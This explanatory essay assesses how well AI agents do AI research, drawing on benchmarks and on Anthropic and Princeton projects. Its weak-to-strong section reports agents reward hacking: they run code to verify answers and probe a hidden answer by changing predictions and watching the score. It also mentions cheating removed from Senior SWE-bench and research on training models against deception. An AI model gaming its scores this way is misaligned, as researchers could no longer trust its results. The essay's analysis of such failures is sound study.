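In October, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, in which agents compete with published research. For nearly all of the 48 tasks, the researchers took the code that accompanied a computer-science paper and deleted the part that was the paper's contribution. An agent has five hours to write a better replacement. It can submit versions during that time for scoring on practice cases, but only its final choice counts. To pass, that version must meet a threshold on every measure and every hidden case, with the deleted code as the standard.

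Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). None of the other 11 agents passed half. All 12 failed the same 16 tasks, so Opus 5.5 passed about 28 of the 32 that at least one agent passed.

Many of the failures were near misses. One task concerns a method for generating video faster by calculating some of the model's attention exactly and estimating the rest. A replacement for this method must take at most 96% of its time and keep picture quality within narrow limits. GPT-6 Astra's replacement was faster than the paper's method on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation, but it failed because two clips fell short on quality. A researcher might well have published the same result.

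A pass can also make an agent's work look better than it is. Opus 5.5 passed a task on a circuit that decides which network packet to send next. Its circuit was the fastest, but it was also among the largest and can't handle queues as big as the ones the original was built for. Neither drawback affected the score. Most agents passed a task about looking up database entries privately, but Muse Wonder 1.0 used a technique from disk storage that shrank the messages far more than any other agent's solution did. Mang and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code. Their score had put GPT-6.1 Sol slightly ahead, though its solution shrank the messages much less.

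The agents had no internet access, but they may have been trained on some of the papers, as models had been on SWE-bench's fixes. Memorization would help less here than on SWE-bench. In a task like the video one, an exact copy of the original would fail because the replacement has to be faster.

### The same models side by side

SWE-bench Verified is a bad yardstick for comparing strong models after OpenAI's audit. AutoLab's 15 program-speeding tasks are a cleaner test of coding, and six models took both AutoLab and PostTrainBench:

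| Model | AutoLab: speeding up programs | AutoLab: developing models | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.36 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 20.2% |
| GLM-5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 13.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 10.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 9.5% |

Coding scores rank the six models in nearly the same order as PostTrainBench does, but the gaps between models differ. Opus 4.6 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 at speeding up programs, but only three points higher at post-training, where each score varies by about two points between runs. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 tied on coding, but GPT-5.4 did twice as well at post-training. AutoLab's own model-development tasks should resemble PostTrainBench most, but they rank the models quite differently. There are only seven of these tasks, which is too few to support a strong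 conclusion.

Differences in agent software also make the scores harder to compare. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 ran PostTrainBench in their developers' own programs, while the other four models used a general one called OpenCode. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's program and 7.7% in OpenCode, so part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may come from the software.

Fewer results are available for comparing the models of late 2026. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Opus 5.5 at 39.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 36.8% on Senior SWE-bench, a harder coding test, with five tasks removed because of cheating. Opus 5.5 also leads Astra on FrontierCS 2. With only two models, two tests would produce the same ranking half the time by chance.

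### Three ways to read the pattern

One explanation is that coding skill does carry over to machine-learning work, but with a delay. The best Claude score on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which looks like the early part of SWE-bench's rise. If this were the full explanation, extra training in coding should also help with post-training. But GPT-5.2 Codex, a variant OpenAI tuned for programming, scored 17.2% on PostTrainBench, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 21.4% in the same agent software. The newer GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8%. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test in these results, and it counts against the explanation. It doesn't rule out transfer, because the Codex variants may have scored lower as a result of stopping early.

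A second explanation is that some broader ability drives both, and that newer models are better at most things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which Sonnet 4.5 scores about 147 and GPT-5.4 about 156. GPT-5.4 also did twice as well as Sonnet 4.5 on PostTrainBench. This explanation fits the Codex results better, because a model can improve at coding without improving in general. If it is right, coding scores are a useful sign of research-engineering skill only as long as developers don't raise them separately, by training on coding tasks or, as with SWE-bench, on the answers. But a single general ability can't easily account for GPT-5.4 doing worse than GLM-5 on AutoLab and much better on PostTrainBench, and working habits such as persistence also matter.

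Between these two, the evidence favours the general ability, but six models and a handful of Codex runs are too few to settle it. The third explanation is that scores on the newer tests correlate with coding scores because the newer tests are also short and scored. If so, the correlation can't show that coding skill transfers to open research. Tasks in PostTrainBench, AutoLab and FrontierCS 2 take longer than a bug fix, but they still last only two to twelve hours, and like METR's tasks they come with the problem already chosen and a way to score it. Even a perfect correlation with SWE-bench would show only that skill on one kind of scored task goes with skill on another, not how well the same agents do on research that nobody has scored.

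PostTrainBench could get closer to that without becoming much more expensive. It could ask an agent for a single model that does well on all seven benchmarks and on several others revealed only afterwards, instead of naming one target. The agent would then have to decide what a good assistant needs and what to give up for it, as the teams behind the official versions did, and the comparison with their 51.1% would be fair.

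## Research projects run by agents, with and without an automatic score

Three projects from 2026 gave agents days to work, rather than the hours that PostTrainBench and AutoLab allow, and left most of the ideas to them. In two of them, both run by Anthropic, a program scored every attempt, and the agents scored far higher than people did. In the third, led from Princeton University, experts instead reviewed two finished papers and rejected both.

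### A weak teacher and a stronger student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to judge all of their work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues study this problem with two models. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the person and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A larger model, the student, stands in for the AI system and trains on those labels. At worst, the student only learns to imitate the teacher, mistakes included; at best, it draws on what it already knows and does as well as if the labels had been correct.

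The score, called "performance gap recovered", places a method between these two cases:

share of gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (ceiling − teacher's result)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 23% of the gap between the two, and one that gets 79.4% right has recovered 97%.

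Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Their best result was 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Each had its own workspace, from which Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers. The agents could share findings and code with each other and submit predictions to an outside program for scoring any number of times.

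At eight hours a day for a week, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Cost may be a fairer comparison. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, 112 hours would cost $16,800. The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar sum. Neither cost includes the time people spent building the task.

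The agents' methods carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging maths answers and 47% on judging code. The second-best recovered 75% on maths and worsened performance on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full account it had recovered 78% on the original task, well below the best method's 97%. The trial is therefore little evidence about the best method. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because they measured the large model's own preferences, which the tested method relies on, too crudely.

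### What people contributed

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, the two models and the datasets, wrote the scoring program, and supplied code for several known methods. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

People also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as looking at the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. More detailed guidance made the agents do worse, because when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

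In Import AI (2026), Clark wrote that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the project. But people also put considerable work into the scoring. Wen and colleagues tried hard to make the tasks resistant to reward hacking, yet predicted none of the tricks the agents found. On the coding task, agents were supposed to train the student from the teacher's labels, but they ran the code to see whether it worked. They could also find a hidden answer by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions prevented this only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. After the researchers patched the tasks, the agents found new tricks.

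The project offers some evidence that AI systems can do without research taste. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for poor judgement about which ones are promising. As with autoresearch, that works only if the good ones can be identified by a score.

### Ten safety failures and 28 researchers

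*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader job given to newer agents. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and carrying out harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each attempt involved about half an hour of training on one GPU.

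Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the new training had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one symptom and neglecting the rest.

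Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Those models were still small, but this is better evidence of transfer than the April project produced.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked in the field for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

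The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which was a severe disadvantage under this scoring. A method that improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third gets zero. Its inventor could perhaps have fixed it in an afternoon if allowed to revise it, as the agents were. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities. In most cases the agents needed hours to overtake the best human idea, so their early attempts were apparently no better than it.

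The agents' results are also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, which makes them look somewhat too good. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and chance moves each score by about three points in either direction. The highest score will then typically be about eight points above the true value. Luck of that size can't explain the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and the human ideas averaged 20%. It could matter for failures where the best human idea scored close to the agents' result.

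On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both train a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Chen and colleagues say the two differ mainly in their refinements. People could therefore come up with the main idea, and much of the agents' advantage probably came from testing variations. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Agents that started without a survey of earlier papers closed 20.7% of the gap there, compared with 29.4% for agents that started with one, though each figure comes from a single run.

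This fits Clark's account of uncreative systems, but it also shows how much those systems depend on published ideas, which so far have come mostly from people.

In this study, starting with a human idea made no measurable difference. Thirty runs that did so performed about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The April agents had done better with different starting points, perhaps mainly because these kept the nine agents from crowding into one approach. The August agents also used a newer model and shared a survey of the literature. In both projects, people had already chosen the problem.

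Another trial came closer to frontier research. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it tested over 50 solutions, and the best brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score came from an automated audit, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The agent had been optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two models may differ more in ordinary use. Even so, the agent worked directly on a production model, so there was no need to assume that a result from a small model would carry over.

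### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on problems that had no scoring program. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question, and an author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, reviewed the result as a conference submission.

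One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model's accuracy falls on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

Each agent had six days, rented GPUs, internet access, $3,000 to spend on model use, and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. People patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final version, but they gave no help with the research.

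The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, wrote code to reproduce their results and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators beforehand how the agents would do, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

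They nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got 2 and the paper on the alarm got 1.

The agent working on the alarm tested a few of the model's internal signals, found none that worked well, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered a version of published methods. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real changes in data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

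In the other paper, the agent chose five traits, such as cheerful and cautious, without a clear reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called this measure "potentially circular". A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything like a personality has changed. The paper also reports that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method that adjusts the model's internal activity. Africa did find it interesting that a model could pick up the style of a misbehaving model without its behaviour.

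### Engineering faults and faults of judgement

Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs to find out how the papers had gone wrong. They provided the examples below, but not the labels in the last column.

| What went wrong | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Small, hand-picked or artificial datasets decided which hypotheses survived | Judgement |
| Early commitment | The traits agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 | Judgement |
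| No fresh start | The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, with over 100 hours left | Judgement |
| Poor use of criticism | When its AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims | Judgement |
| Unused resources | Both agents spent less than half of their model budget | Project management |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Project management |
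| Unsafe code handling | One agent saved an access token in its code repository | Engineering |

The reviewers' main objections were to faults of judgement. Simple programs could have caught the extra pages and prompted the agents to keep working, but they would not have shown the alarm agent that six quick failures were a poor reason to give up on the question.

The agents treated an open question much like a scored one. They tried an idea quickly, looked at the result and dropped the idea if it failed. This worked well in Anthropic's projects because people had already made sure the test was fair. For the open question, the agents had to design their own tests, and made them too small or too artificial to show much. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so those were the first they dropped because of bad tests. Africa observed that the hypotheses grew "narrower and less interesting"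 as the agent discarded each one.

To check that OpenClaw wasn't the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and had a program restart the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for larger tests or for writing. It did better than the first attempt in finding and using a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. The restarts kept the agent from stopping early but didn't correct its poor judgement, although this was a single run with no published score from a reviewer.

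### What two rejected papers can show

Two failures are very weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If agents produced an acceptable paper half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. Even with a success rate of 77%, both would fail about 5% of the time. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate two attempts would both be rejected about half the time.

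The logs are more informative than the count because similar faults appeared in both projects, again with a different model, and in two earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off. Bad luck on one question is therefore an unlikely explanation. The faults may still be specific to models of that generation. Extra reasoning had already improved the agents' writing and literature reviews, and stronger models have since come out. Anthropic also limits Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, on frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not meaningfully include it.

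The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. These biases could have lowered the scores a little, but the word-counting measure and the conclusion that no signal works because a few failed would be faults in anyone's paper. The agents may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no good answer.

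The cases also don't show how much frontier research resembles either project. A lab may need few papers of the kind NeurIPS accepts and many improvements to a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Anthropic's August project also used Claude Opus 4.8, and with a score to work toward, the model ran machine-learning experiments well enough to improve on published methods. A lack of engineering skill therefore can't explain the rejected papers. The missing score may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The August agents could submit about 150 attempts, keep the best, and reuse existing ideas, while the agents writing papers had to deliver one paper that contributed something new.

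### How earlier successes were judged

Most earlier evidence comes from projects with an automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues list 31 benchmarks and experiments on automated AI research. A program or a set of tests mainly determines the result in 22 of them, an AI model grades the work in five, and people grade it in four. Many of the 22 are benchmarks, which record failures as well as successes, so the figure isn't a count of successes.

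Ten of the 22 are experiments in which AI systems tried to improve models, algorithms or other agents. All ten, including Karpathy's autoresearch and the weak-to-strong project, used some form of automatic evaluation. The successes outside this group are fewer and less clear. AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi, another AI system, had a paper accepted at a major language-technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers.

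In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly find the clearest successes where an automatic checker decides which proposals count. In FunSearch, for example, a language model wrote programs and an evaluator kept those that worked, which led to new results in mathematics. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had released the settings or records needed to reproduce a run.

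Part of this pattern could come from researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to score, since this would produce more successes on those tasks even if agents were equally good at others. The survey evidence shows that agents have rarely proved themselves without a score, but it doesn't show that they can't.

### Turning an open problem into a scored one

Someone who thinks frontier AI research is mostly short, checkable work can reply that an open problem is just one that nobody has written a score for yet, and that agents can take it over once somebody does. Wen and colleagues expect something like this in safety research, where they think the bottleneck is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

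To score the alarm project automatically, someone could collect datasets in which the model's accuracy had fallen and others in which it had not, then measure how well each alarm distinguished between the two. An agent could then try hundreds of designs. But the choice of datasets would matter a great deal, because the rejected alarm performed fairly well on artificial changes and poorly on real ones. An expert would have to find enough real examples and decide which changes count as harmful.

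The score would still miss part of the question. The researchers wanted an alarm that works because of something special about this type of model, and an explanation of why it works. A good copy of an older method would score well without meeting either goal. For the project on personality traits, finding a good measure was itself much of the research. The agent did create a score, by counting words, but the reviewer objected that it measured the wrong thing.

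In both of Anthropic's projects, people familiar with the field wrote or chose the scores. Wen and colleagues don't say how many hours this took. Chen and colleagues started from benchmarks built by other research teams and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. They used three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, plus a hidden one for each failure, which makes at least 40. If they inspected every benchmark separately and spent two minutes on each item, the reading took about 67 hours. That excludes the benchmarks they rejected and the years of work that went into the original benchmarks.

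Whether an automatic score is worth building depends partly on how often people can reuse it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, three to design a sound test and seven to find a method that does well on it. If agents cut the seven weeks to half a week, the project takes 3.5 weeks and goes 2.9 times as fast. If the same test then serves six projects, the work takes 6 weeks instead of 45, which is 7.5 times as fast. A laboratory therefore gains most on problems that come up repeatedly, such as making training faster.

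Reuse also gives agents more time to find what the score leaves out. Chen and colleagues required every method to preserve a model's general abilities and checked this with three further benchmarks, but the check rejected only clear losses. For each of the ten failures, the best method reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten methods still passed. The researchers report this and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. A company that used such a score to train a product could end up with a model that is more honest but ignores more of its users' requests.

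The agents' methods generalised when they were tuned on several benchmarks for a failure, but not when they were tuned on only one. However, people can add benchmarks only for failures they have thought of. Chen and colleagues note that new or very rare failures have no benchmarks, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. They suggest having AI systems build an evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. A person or system would still have to notice the behaviour and recognise it as a failure.

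AI reviewers might provide a score for research that doesn't fit any benchmark. In the Princeton project, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, so an agent could in principle revise its paper until it met those objections. Kirgis and colleagues warn that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the agents' own reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. One of the outside AI reviewers did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A fair test would check whether the reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones.

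Human reviewers' judgments are also an unreliable score. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An agent could exploit this by submitting many papers. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an agent that submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

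The defender's best examples are problems that already have good scores. Laboratories routinely measure training speed and loss, and have benchmarks for many of the skills they want in a model. Kirgis and colleagues cite a claim by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, although the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention it. For problems like these, people have already done most of the work of writing the score. They have done much less of it for questions such as which new ability to pursue, or whether a disappointing result should end a line of research.
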